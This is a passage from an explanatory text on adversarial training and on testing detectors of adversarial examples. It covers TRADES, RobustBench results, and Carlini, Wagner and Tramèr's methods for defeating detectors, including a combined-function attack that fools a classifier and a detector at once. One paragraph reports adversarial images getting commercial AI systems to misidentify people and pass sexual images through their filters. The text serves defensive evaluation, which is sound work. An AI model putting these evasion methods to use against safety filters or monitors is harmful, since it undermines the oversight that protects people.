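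Most of these tests used the same kind of attack for retraining and testing, and nearly all of them altered features instead of real emails. In the Android tests by Berger and colleagues, retraining on Coordinate Greedy samples did not help MaMaDroid catch real apps with relocated code. That failure is consistent with RAD's proof, which covers only the imitations that the oracle can produce.

### One round on real programs

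Fang, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *DeepDetectNet vs RLAttackNet*, ran one round of retraining with working Windows programs. Their detector, DeepDetectNet, is a neural network that takes 2,478 features of a file as input. Most of these features indicate which system functions the program uses. They trained the detector on 80% of a set of 3,746 harmless and 3,628 malicious files.

The attack tool, RLAttackNet, learned by trial and error which of 218 changes to make to a file, such as adding a particular system function or renaming a section. It received only the detector's label, "malicious" or "benign", and could make up to 100 changes to each file. To check that the modified files labelled benign still worked, the researchers ran them in an isolated environment and compared their structure with that of the originals.

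The tool succeeded in 574 of 3,000 attempts, or 19.13%. The researchers added the 574 imitations to their data and retrained the detector. Against the retrained detector, the tool succeeded in 93 of another 3,000 attempts, or 3.1%.

This is a stronger test than retesting the detector on the old imitations, because the tool generated new ones. But it used the same 218 changes, so the result doesn't show how the detector would handle a different method of disguise. The tool was also still learning during the 3,000 attempts. It rarely succeeded in the first 1,500 attempts against the original detector, so its success rate in the second half must have been well above 19%. The tool may have needed more attempts to learn to defeat the retrained detector.

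The share of test malware that the detector missed fell from 1.93% (14 of 726 files) to 0.83% (7 of 841), but the two test sets differ. The second has 115 more files, which matches a fifth of the added imitations. The AUROC, the measure used earlier for generated images, rose from 0.989 to 0.996. Neither the miss rate nor the AUROC shows how many harmless files the detector flags at the threshold in use.

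### Retraining inside every training step

RAD trains a classifier fully before it attacks. Adversarial training, in the narrower sense that most research on neural networks uses, attacks the classifier throughout training. Its objective is

min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part finds the permitted change δ that increases the loss most for a sample x with true class y. E is the average over the training data, and the outer part looks for parameters that keep the average worst-case loss low.

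The computer takes a small batch of images, holds θ fixed, and alters each image with the repeated gradient-sign method. It then holds the altered images fixed, adjusts θ slightly to classify them correctly, and moves on to the next batch. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical recipe for CIFAR-10. The attack starts from random noise and takes ten steps of 2/255, and no colour value may change by more than 8/255.

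Unlike RAD, this method discards each altered image after use and makes a new one the next time, so the images adapt as the classifier changes. However, it has no stopping rule that guarantees the final classifier has already been trained on the imitations most likely to fool it. It also normally alters samples from every class, whereas RAD alters only malicious ones.

For a linear classifier, the inner part can be solved without a search. The made-up malware detector from earlier had 100 weights of +0.1 or −0.1, so with ε = 0.05 the worst case was always a drop of 0.5 in the score. With those weights, a malicious file must score above 0.5, rather than above 0, to still be detected after the worst-case attack. Adversarial training therefore requires a margin of ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, which it can achieve by raising the scores of malicious files or by choosing smaller weights.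 Neural networks have no such formula, so the quality of their adversarial training depends on how well the attack approximates the worst case.

### Setting a price with TRADES

The min-max objective looks only at altered samples. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, includes the unaltered sample as well and lets the defender choose how much weight to give each goal. For each sample, it minimises

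L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ ∈ S of D(p(x), p(x + δ))

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities the classifier gives to the classes, and D measures how much two such lists differ. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered samples. The second penalises answers that change under attack, whether or not they were originally correct. A larger β gives robust accuracy more weight relative to clean accuracy.

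Suppose there are two classes, and one set of parameters gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 for a genuine photograph and 0.6 after the attack. The first term is −ln 0.9, or 0.11, and D, usually the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is 0.23. A second set gives 0.7 and 0.6, so the first term is 0.36 and D is 0.02. With β = 1, the totals are 0.33 and 0.38, so the first set has the lower loss. With β = 5, which Bartoldson and colleagues used, the totals are 1.24 and 0.46, so the second set does.

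A higher β therefore favours a less confident classifier. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli report in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) that robust networks typically give the right class a probability of 60% to 70% on CIFAR-10 photographs they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often give it at least 95%. A defender who rejects inputs below a fixed confidence has to choose a new threshold after retraining, or many genuine samples will be rejected.

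### What to monitor after each round

A drop in accuracy on genuine samples is the easiest harm from retraining to measure, but it doesn't always happen. In *Adversarial Attacks on Classifiers for Eye-based User Modelling*, Hagestedt, Backes and Bulling (2020) used recordings of 20 people to retrain a classifier that uses eye movements to tell whether someone is reading a comic, a newspaper or a textbook. Accuracy on unaltered recordings stayed about the same after they added adversarial samples made from 10% or 50% of the training data. They suggest the new samples may have filled in areas where the classifier had too little data.

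The benefit varied much more between attacks. The retrained classifier's accuracy was between 40% and 70% against new untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong answer. Some targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong answer, still pushed accuracy below 33%, the level of guessing. The researchers had retrained the classifier only on untargeted samples. That was enough for the two detectors described earlier to recognise targeted samples too, but evidently it isn't always enough. One successful attack, which made newspaper reading look like comic reading, needed changes larger than the usual differences between genuine samples.

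These differences between classes are a reason to measure false alarms by group as well. Suppose a face-recognition system wrongly rejects 1% of 10,000 genuine attempts before retraining and 1.3% afterwards. This small overall increase can hide a much larger one in a smaller group. If 9,000 of the attempts come from one group, whose rate fell to 0.9%, the rate for the other 1,000 attempts is now 4.9%.

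Such a gap is plausible because retraining moves the boundary most where the imitations are. In the celebrity-photograph experiments described earlier, attacks between young white men succeeded more than twice as often as those between random pairs. Genuine faces from a group that is easy to impersonate may therefore be rejected more often after retraining. The defender needs enough genuine samples from each group to detect this. A classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate still has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of raising no false alarms on 300 genuine samples.

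Accuracy on adversarial samples can also mislead if the classifier has learned to resist little beyond the attack used in training. The problem is worst with single-step attacks, which defenders use to save time. The classifier can learn to produce gradients that send a single step in a useless direction, while an attack that takes several steps still succeeds. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports results on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Under a strong attack within the largest budget tested, a network trained with a single-step method had 0.00% robust accuracy, while one trained with ten steps had 4.13%. Within the smallest budget, the same two methods gave 22.68% and 23.78%, so a test at that level would hardly have shown a difference.

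Robust overfitting, a slower form of overfitting, can occur even with a strong training attack. As training continues, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training samples but starts to fall on new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter described this in 2020 and found that stopping training at the right time was a good remedy. A defender can do this by setting aside some samples, attacking them again after each stage of training, and keeping the version of the classifier that did best against these attacks. The samples used to choose the version can't serve as the final test.

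Retraining also takes more computing time. Ten rounds of RAD with 5,000 malicious samples require ten training runs and 50,000 simulated attacks. The simulations take about 42 minutes at 0.05 seconds each, the time Hagestedt and colleagues report for their attack. Li and colleagues saved time by grouping similar malicious samples and attacking only the centre of each group, with little effect on accuracy. The eye-movement classifier took four to five minutes to retrain on a laptop, compared with less than one minute for ordinary training. For neural networks, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation.

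### The best results so far

RobustBench is a public leaderboard for classifiers that resist small changes to images. It tests them with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, and lowers a classifier's score if someone finds a stronger attack. The table shows selected results for CIFAR-10 as of April 2026, with changes of up to 8/255 (slightly less for TRADES).

| Training method | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
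|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial training with repeated steps | 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Larger network, additional photographs | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 50 million synthetic images | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 300 million synthetic images (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The best classifier, a 2024 model, misclassifies about 6% of photographs when they are unaltered and another 20% once someone alters them. Another model, MeanSparse, reached 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced that to 73.10%, which puts it second. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks the 2024 model first.

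Results are worse with more classes. On CIFAR-100, the best RobustBench entry has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. In all these figures, any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker, so impersonation should succeed less often under the same limit on changes to the image. However, an impersonator wearing printed glasses isn't restricted to changes of 8/255.

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more data would close the remaining gap. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted a formula to the results. The formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. Their best model took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

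They also estimated from a small study that people would label only about 90% of the attacked images correctly. The attack had changed the other images so much that the original label no longer fitted, so 100% accuracy is not a sensible target for this test. Even a small budget can therefore produce samples whose original label is wrong, and a defender who adds them under that label trains on errors.

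*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), which focuses on scaling rather than adversarial training, tested existing image classifiers with random noise, geometric masks, inserted objects and changes of style. The average success rate of these attacks fell by 13.4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of parameters. At that rate, cutting it from 40% to 20% takes a network about 31 times as large. A shorter account of the work, *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, reports a reduction of only about 3.2% for ten times as much training data. None of the attacks used the classifier's gradients, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would resist an attacker who has its parameters.

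### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Robust classifiers usually have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones, but researchers disagree about whether this is unavoidable. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) cites a 2019 theoretical analysis by Tsipras and colleagues as the main argument that it is.

Suppose, in an example similar to that of Tsipras and colleagues, that one feature points to the correct class 95% of the time and the attacker can't alter it enough to matter. Another 100 very noisy features each average +0.3 for one class and −0.3 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Their combined average is right 99.9% of the time, so an ordinary classifier will rely on it. But an attacker who can change each feature by 0.6 can make the noisy features of one class look exactly like those of the other. A classifier that ignores the noisy features is right 95% of the time with or without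 an attack. By Tsipras and colleagues' theorem, a classifier with a clean accuracy of 96% could have a robust accuracy of at most 76%.

No method of retraining can avoid this, because the useful features are the ones the attacker can forge. Whether the same limit applies to real data depends on how closely they resemble the example. In the detector example with scores from 0 to 7, robustness does not reduce accuracy on the given files until the attacker can shift scores by more than the gap between the classes.

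Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that part of the trade-off comes from how researchers define robustness. The usual objectives require the classifier to give the same answer for every permitted change, even when the change alters the correct probabilities. They proposed a definition that lets the answer change with those probabilities. The images that people could no longer label correctly after an attack show that permitted changes can alter the correct probabilities, at least at 8/255.

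The accuracy gap between existing robust and ordinary models depends heavily on which models are compared. On CIFAR-10, the best robust model is only 1.1 points less accurate than the ordinary network on RobustBench, but that network is smaller and was trained without synthetic images. The best ordinary classifier that Bunzel found is 99.5% accurate, 5.8 points above the robust model.

Bunzel compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. Where an ordinary model of identical design existed, the robust model's accuracy on genuine samples was lower by an average of 7.9 points for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, 14.0 for CIFAR-100 and 8.5 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. These averages include old and weak models, so they overstate the accuracy lost with the best current methods. A few robust models did better than their ordinary counterparts, by at most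 0.4 points, though some of those comparisons used only a similar design. On ImageNet, Bunzel deliberately used ordinary models trained with an older recipe, which makes the robust ones look better.

A defender should keep the original classifier and test it on the same genuine samples as every retrained version. Papers on new defences often leave this comparison out. For instance, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a modest drop in clean accuracy and calls it a common trade-off. The drop is relative to a network that had already undergone adversarial training, so it doesn't include the accuracy lost in that earlier training.

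The argument that the current loss of accuracy is unavoidable seems weak for photographs with small changes. People would still recognise about 90% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images, while the best classifier recognises 74%, so the images must contain information that the classifier doesn't use.

Salvatore and colleagues offer a possible reason. They studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these images vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, whereas real photographs of one class vary in only about 20. The network therefore confidently classifies a vast range of noise as, say, a cat, and any photograph of something else is close to an image that it wrongly classifies as a cat. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher when the number of dimensions was lower. This correlation doesn't prove that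 reducing the number would make a network robust, and even for the most robust networks tested, the number was still far from that of real photographs.

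## Testing the retrained classifier against an informed attacker

A classifier that recognises the imitations in its training data may still accept new ones, as Thakur and colleagues found when they repeated their attacks on the retrained version. A defender therefore also needs to test the classifier against attackers who know about the retraining.

### The order of the tests

Before any attack, the defender uses genuine samples held out from training to set the threshold for flagging an input. The threshold then stays fixed, and every later result should appear with the false alarm rate at that threshold.

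The defender should count an impersonation as successful if the classifier gives the imitation the target's label and nothing flags it, and should count other wrong labels separately. Those would satisfy an attacker who only wants to avoid being identified, but not one who wants to pass as the target.

There are four tests:

1. Replay imitations made against the old classifier, using ones kept out of the retraining.
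2. Make new imitations against the old classifier, with a stronger attack than the one used for retraining.
3. Attack the retrained classifier directly, with full access to its parameters and to those of any detector.
4. Train a substitute in the same way on different data, attack the substitute, and submit the resulting imitations to the retrained classifier.

| Test | If the attack succeeds | If the attack fails |
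|---|---|---|
| Replay | The retraining did not work, perhaps because of wrong labels or a programming error | The classifier has learned to handle these samples, but perhaps no others |
| Stronger attack, unaware of the defence | Attackers can beat the defence without knowing it exists | The defence stops this attack when the attacker doesn't know about the defence |
| Direct attack | The defence fails against anyone who has its parameters | The defence resists this kind of change, or the attack was badly designed |
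| Substitute | Keeping the parameters secret is not enough | Secrecy helps against attackers whose substitute is no better than this one |

For the second test, a defender who retrained on gradient-sign samples could use the Carlini-Wagner attack, set to produce imitations well past the decision boundary. If this attack succeeds, the defender can stop testing and repair the defence, because better-informed attackers will succeed too. The fourth test is worth running only if the defence passed the second and failed the third, since an attack that fails with the real parameters should also fail with those of a substitute model.

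An attacker needs no special method to directly attack a classifier with an extra "adversarial" class. The Carlini-Wagner objective compares the target class's raw output with the highest raw output among the other classes, which now include "adversarial". The attack therefore lowers the "adversarial" output when it is the highest of these. Attacking a classifier with a separate detector takes more work, because the attacker has to fool both models with one image.

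### Carlini and Wagner's tests

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, is a good model for the last three tests. They examined ten detection methods from seven papers, including three described earlier: Grosse and colleagues' extra class, Gong and colleagues' separate detector, and Metzen and colleagues' inner-layer detector. Every attack aimed at a chosen wrong class, so the results measure impersonation rather than just evasion.

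The first two defences caught nearly all adversarial samples of handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of them. Carlini and Wagner trained both on samples from their own attack, then made new samples against the unprotected classifier. The extra-class classifier flagged 98.5% of these and gave the correct digit for half of the rest. The separate detector caught 98%.

When Carlini and Wagner attacked the defences directly, they succeeded every time and had to change the images only slightly more than they did without a defence. The average straight-line distance between an original and its imitation rose from 2.05 with no defence to 2.26 for the extra class and 2.31 for the separate detector, increases of about 10% and 13%. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a digit, the change to each pixel grew from about 7% to 8% of the range between black and white.

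To fool the classifier and the separate detector together, Carlini and Wagner combined them into one function with N + 1 outputs. The first N are the classifier's raw outputs, Z_F(x)ᵢ for class i. The last one stands for "adversarial":

G(x)_{N+1} = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ

Z_D(x) is the detector's raw output, which is positive when the detector classifies the image as adversarial and negative when it classifies the image as genuine. Suppose the classifier's highest output is 8, for the target class, and the detector's output is 0.5. The combined function's last output is then (1 + 0.5) × 8 = 12, which is higher than all the others, so the combined function classifies the image as adversarial. If the attacker changes the image until the detector's output is −0.25, the last output falls to (1 − 0.25) × 8 = 6. The target class now has the highest output, so the image fools both models.

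The construction works as long as the classifier's highest raw output is positive. The attacker can then treat G as an ordinary classifier and run an existing attack on it.

The exact form of the function matters because the attack has to balance keeping the change to the image small against getting a wrong answer, and a constant sets their relative weight. If the function's value varies by several orders of magnitude, no single constant works for the whole search. G avoids this problem because its values stay on roughly the same scale as the classifier's raw outputs.

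A tester who stopped after the first attack would have greatly overestimated another of the ten defences, which ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flagged images whose answers varied. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with a combined function of the same form, but the defence still caught 60% of the samples because the measure of variation used probabilities instead of raw outputs, so its scale changed too much. They then used the sum of the losses for several versions of the network instead, each with different parts switched off, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

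It was nevertheless the strongest of the ten. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it made the attacker change each image about five times as much, but people still couldn't see the change.

### Photographs and substitute models

Results on digits often did not carry over to photographs. On CIFAR-10, the extra class and the separate detector had to flag 40% of genuine images to catch 70% of adversarial ones, even when the attacker did not know about them. If 1 input in 1,000 were adversarial, these rates would produce 70 true alerts and nearly 40,000 false ones per 100,000 inputs. Neither defence's designers had claimed it worked on CIFAR-10.

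One of the other defences worked on the digit data only because the pixels at the edge of a genuine digit image are nearly always black, and the attack had lightened them slightly. An attacker who knows this can leave those pixels unchanged.

The inner-layer detector, designed for photographs, caught 99% of samples from simple attacks such as the gradient-sign step, but only 81% from the Carlini-Wagner attack. At that setting, it also flagged 28% of genuine images. Carlini and Wagner had difficulty training this detector, so a better-trained version might have done somewhat better.

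Their direct attack also defeated the retrained classifier. The average distance rose by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but it was still small. Spread over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 photograph, 0.227 amounts to about one step out of 255 per value.

For the substitute test, Carlini and Wagner split the training digits in half and trained an extra-class classifier on each half. They attacked the first classifier with full access to its parameters and tested the resulting images on the second. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, with an average distance of 5.3. When neither classifier had the defence, the success rate was also 98% and the average distance was 5.1, so the extra class made almost no difference.

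Lacking the parameters hindered the attacker much more than the defence did. The distance more than doubled, from 2.26 for the direct attack to 5.3 for the substitute attack. Carlini and Wagner say people begin to notice changes to these digits at a distance of about 3.8, so a person checking the images might spot the substitute attack. The inner-layer detector gave a similar result when tested on digits against an attacker who knew the classifier but not the detector. Samples that only just fooled the substitute detector succeeded 84% of the time, and those with 28% more distortion succeeded 98%.

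Carlini and Wagner recommend that designers report at least the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate. Many papers give a combined accuracy, which can hide the fact that a detector flags half of all genuine images.

### A good detector implies a good classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2. This limits how much easier detection can be than correct classification. Many researchers had expected detection to be easier because the defender only has to notice that something is wrong.

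In this proof, a "detector" is a classifier that can also reject an input. A detector is robust at distance ε on a genuine sample x if it labels x correctly and either gives each input within ε of x the same label or rejects it. A detector that rejects everything is not robust, because it fails to label x.

The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the input. If the detector gives a label, return that label.
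2. If the detector rejects the input, search all inputs within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts. Return the label of that input.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2, to x̂. Any input within ε of x that the detector accepts has the correct label, so if the detector accepts x̂, the label of x̂ is correct. If the detector rejects x̂, the search is certain to find an accepted input within ε/2 of x̂, because x itself is one. Any input the search finds is within ε of x, so its label is also correct. The classifier is therefore right in both cases.

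For example, suppose a harmless file has a score of 0, and a detector robust at distance 2 labels each file between −2 and 2 harmless or rejects it. An attacker moves the file to 1, and the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches between 0 and 2 for a file the detector accepts. It can always find the original at 0, and any other file the detector accepts in that range is also labelled harmless.

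This classifier is impractical because, for a neural network, searching all images within a given distance takes far too much computation. But the construction needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr points to evidence that robust classifiers are limited more by data than by computing power. If so, a very robust detector should be as surprising as a very robust classifier. The proof does not establish this last step, which is a judgement about current methods.

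Defenders can use the proof to check published claims quickly, by comparing a detector's claimed robustness at distance ε with the accuracy of the best known classifier at ε/2. If a paper gives only error rates, they can subtract the false alarm rate, the miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. For one CIFAR-10 detector, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5% against changes of up to 4 in straight-line distance, so the claimed robust accuracy was at least 56%. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% at a distance of 2.

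The results reported for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier far more robust than the best available. One of the 12 was the extra-class detector of Grosse and colleagues, whose results on digits implied 98% robust accuracy, compared with 94% for the best classifier. The main reason was that most designers had tested their detectors against only a fixed set of attacks and treated the results as if they applied to every attack.

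The same check works with newer results. The best robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 in the previous section was 73.71%, for changes of up to 8/255. A claim that a detector reaches 90% at 16/255 would imply a large improvement on that, and anyone defending the claim ought to explain why the improvement had gone unnoticed.

Tramèr also proved the reverse. A classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier would give any other input within ε/2 a different label. Ignoring computation, a detector may therefore tolerate changes up to twice as large as a classifier can, but no larger. Defences with mathematically proven robustness fit this result well. One such detector had 37% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and one such classifier had 39% at 4/255.

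The result applies only to changes measured by a proper distance, for which going directly from A to C is never longer than going through B. The size of a printed patch, measured by the number of adjoining pixels it covers, is not such a distance, so the proof does not directly apply to the eyeglasses.

### Published defences under independent attack

A weak direct attack can make a poor defence look robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference, all presented as able to withstand attackers with full access. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker. The researchers defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

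Some of the defences included a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding colour values. Athalye and colleagues ran this step normally but replaced it with a smooth approximation when they calculated the gradient. Other defences altered each image at random before classifying it. The researchers attacked these by averaging the gradient over many random alterations, so that the attack worked for most of those alterations.

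The two defences that did not rely on useless gradients both retrained the classifier on adversarial samples. Adversarial training with repeated steps kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of about 8/255, close to the 44% listed for it on the current RobustBench leaderboard. The other defence kept 15% at half that budget.

Adversarial training worked less well when combined with one of the weaker defences, which converted each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. The combination had a reported accuracy of 80%, but the new attack reduced this to 30%, well below the accuracy of adversarial training alone. The designers had trained the network against a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

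Athalye and colleagues list signs that a test attack is failing for technical reasons:

- A single step succeeds more often than repeated steps.
- An attack without access to the parameters succeeds more often than one with access.
- The attack doesn't reach 100% success with an unlimited budget.
- Random guessing finds adversarial samples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

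The third sign is particularly easy to check in impersonation attacks. With no limit on the perturbation, the attacker could replace the image with a genuine photograph of the target, so if the attack still fails, its search must be poor.

They also recommend trying several attacks and counting an image as protected only if all of them fail on it. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on images 1 to 50 out of 100, and another fools it on images 41 to 90. Each succeeds half the time, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on 90 images.

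By 2020, most designers were testing their defences with adaptive attacks, but the defences were hardly more robust. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, even though nearly all of the original papers had included an adaptive attack. The researchers chose the defences to cover different ideas rather than at random, but they reported on all those they had initially selected.

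One of the thirteen defences resembles those described earlier. Its designers trained a separate detector for each class to accept genuine samples of that class and reject altered samples of the others. A classifier chose a class for the input, and that class's detector then accepted or rejected the input. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected this defence to withstand attack.

The designers' own attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the score of whichever wrong-class detector was already highest. If the classifier had labelled a cat as a dog, the attack might raise the truck detector's score, which made no difference to the result. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class at a time, made the classifier choose it, and then raised the score of that class's detector. In effect, they tried to impersonate every wrong class and kept the best attempt.

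With the false alarm rate at 5%, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. In a second version of the defence, which used only the detectors' scores to choose the class, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%. The defence still offered some protection, but the second version did worse than adversarial training alone.

Another of the thirteen defences flagged an image if random noise changed the classifier's answer, or if an attack needed too many steps to change it. Its designers had tried to beat both checks with a loss made of four terms. Tramèr and colleagues used a simpler attack, making an imitation that the classifier accepted very confidently and then moving it back towards the original until it passed both checks. On CIFAR-10, this reduced accuracy to 0%, and the defence flagged none of the imitations.

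Tramèr and colleagues found that an adaptive attack is probably badly designed if it does no better than one that ignores the defence. They also found that automated tools can't replace attacks designed by hand. AutoAttack, which RobustBench uses, was tested on four of the defences they studied and only partly defeated two that they broke completely. It also can't be applied directly to many detectors.

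A detector can also pass Tramèr's check on published claims without being robust. One of the two detectors that passed claimed 66% robust accuracy, below the 79% that the best classifier achieved at half the distance. Yet it was among the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues had already broken.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Testing has improved but is still uneven. The protocol in *FeatureLens* (2025) uses samples from three standard attacks and a ready-made collection of adversarial images, and lists no attack on the detector itself. The detector test by Bechtle and colleagues, described earlier, has the same limitation. These results belong to the second test and don't measure how well the detectors withstand informed attackers.

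*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a detector trained on samples from projected gradient descent and tested on four other attacks. The paper also includes an adaptive attack, which takes the detector into account. Success against the four other attacks is encouraging but doesn't replace the adaptive test, because none of them is designed to evade the detector.

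*USAD* (2026) gives the attacker full access to both the classifier and the detector. Its attack maximises the classifier's loss minus the detector's measure of suspicion. The formula has no constant to balance these two terms, so one may dominate the search, as happened in some of the attacks that Tramèr and colleagues improved. A tester should at least try several weights before accepting the result.

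The most detailed recent test comes from Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a copy of it, which they call a verifier, to give the correct label to adversarial samples. Every training sample comes from an attack on both networks at once. After training, the classifier labels each input, and the system rejects the input if the verifier gives that label too low a probability.

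The method also uses "activation signatures", patterns inside the classifier that are typical of genuine samples of each class. During training, the attack makes each imitation match the signature of the class it imitates, which is meant to produce harder samples.

For each test, the researchers kept 1,000 targeted samples that fooled the classifier. Every attack was also designed to evade the verifier. The table shows the average over three training runs. The second and third columns use projected gradient descent with changes of up to 8/255. The figures in these two columns don't quite add up to 100% because the third column uses a separate threshold for each class.

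| Images | Caught at 5% false alarms | Accepted | Accepted, Carlini-Wagner attack with distance up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 38.8% | 57.2% | 95.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 41.7% | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 (photographs) | 46.9% | 51.3% | 37.6% |

Two other attacks with the same limit of 8/255 gave almost the same results. Four simpler detectors did far worse, missing between 97% and 100% of the samples when the researchers attacked each one directly.

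The results in the last column depend partly on image size. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 photograph by 8/255 produces a change with a straight-line length of about 1.7, so a limit of 3 allows much larger changes than those used to train the verifier. STL-10 photographs are normally 96 pixels wide instead of 32, which raises that length to about 5.2. If the researchers kept that size, the STL-10 attack was limited to smaller changes than those used in training, which may explain why it did so much worse than the CIFAR-10 attack.

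Training against attacks on the verifier accounts for nearly all of the benefit. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, removing this training raised the share of adversarial samples that the verifier accepted from 53.8% to 99.8%. The AUROC fell to about 0.01, so the verifier almost always scored an adversarial sample as less suspicious than a genuine one. The signatures did not help with detection. The CIFAR-10 verifier accepted 57.2% of adversarial samples with signatures and 51.1% without them. However, it was less accurate on genuine images without them.

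A detector that catches 39% of imitations at a 5% false-alarm rate is of limited use where imitations are rare. If 1 input in 1,000 were an imitation, it would produce 39 true alerts and about 5,000 false ones per 100,000 inputs. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector caught 21.5% of imitations.

It is also unclear whether the verifier stops more attacks than retraining the classifier itself would. The verifier stopped about 43% of the CIFAR-10 samples. Tramèr and colleagues report over 40% robust accuracy for a network of the same design after ordinary adversarial training, and they counted any wrong answer as a success for the attacker, which is a harder test for the defence. The verifier's main advantage may be that the original classifier keeps its 93% accuracy on the images the verifier doesn't reject.

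These modest figures are more believable than the near-perfect ones from earlier detectors, and they easily pass Tramèr's check. *GraphRectify* (2026), also by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, is about transferring a detector from one network to another. Its final tests likewise use attacks designed to evade the detector.

### Attackers who know less

Defenders may reply that real attackers rarely have the parameters of a security system, or even know how it was trained. Many, like the people who wore masks to fool ID.me, don't optimise anything. A defence that fails against a direct attack could still stop most of the fraud a company faces.

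Carlini and Wagner's own results give some support for this, since the attacker without the parameters had to change the digits more than twice as much. The attacker's substitute was also unusually good, because it had the same design as the real classifier and its training data came from the same collection. Someone who has to guess the design and collect their own data might do worse.

Attacks developed on a substitute work better when the substitute closely resembles the target. *RAID* (2025) tested attacks on seven systems that detect AI-generated images. Attacks on one system transferred well to others built on the same kind of network. Among the systems based on CLIP, a publicly available model that links images with text, the lowest success rate was 77.6%. A company that builds its classifier on a popular public model therefore gives attackers a good substitute.

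Public models were also enough to fool several commercial AI systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered images using ordinary projected gradient descent on a group of public CLIP models. They submitted the images to systems that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without knowing the systems' parameters or design. Their aims included making a system mistake one person for another and getting sexual images past its filters. Success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

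The experiment shows that attackers don't always need inside knowledge, but it doesn't test how well a classifier retrained on such images would resist them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers in practice often choose simpler methods, such as physical stickers. But attackers can test their images in private first and discard the ones that fail.

The defenders' reply is therefore a good reason to run the substitute test, but not to stop after the second test. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defender should at least assume that the attacker knows the classifier's design and training method and can query it. A defender can vary the remaining assumptions, such as how much training data the attacker has. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) took this approach with nine defences, comparing how each performed against attackers of different strengths who did not have its parameters.

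The weight each test deserves depends on where the classifier runs. A bank that keeps its face-recognition model on its own server and hides the scores can reasonably give more weight to the substitute test than to the direct attack, although an insider might still be able to carry out the direct attack. If the model is part of an app on customers' phones, an attacker may be able to extract the parameters, which makes the direct attack the more realistic test.

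## How long retraining protects and what to add to it

A retrained classifier that passes every test on the day it goes into use can still fail a month later, because it has learned to handle only the attacks in its training data and similar ones. Attackers may switch to another method, make larger changes, or use a new generator, such as a face-swapping program released after the retraining. For example, the Android classifier described earlier learned to catch relocated code when it was trained on real altered apps, but it caught none of those apps after training on two other attacks.

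### Why protection fades

Suppose a malware detector reads two features of a file, *a* and *b*. In harmless files, *a* is between 0 and 2 and *b* is 0, while a typical malicious file is at (6, 2). The detector adds the two numbers and flags any total above 5. An attacker finds a way to hide *a*, so the malicious file appears as (0, 2) and the detector accepts it.

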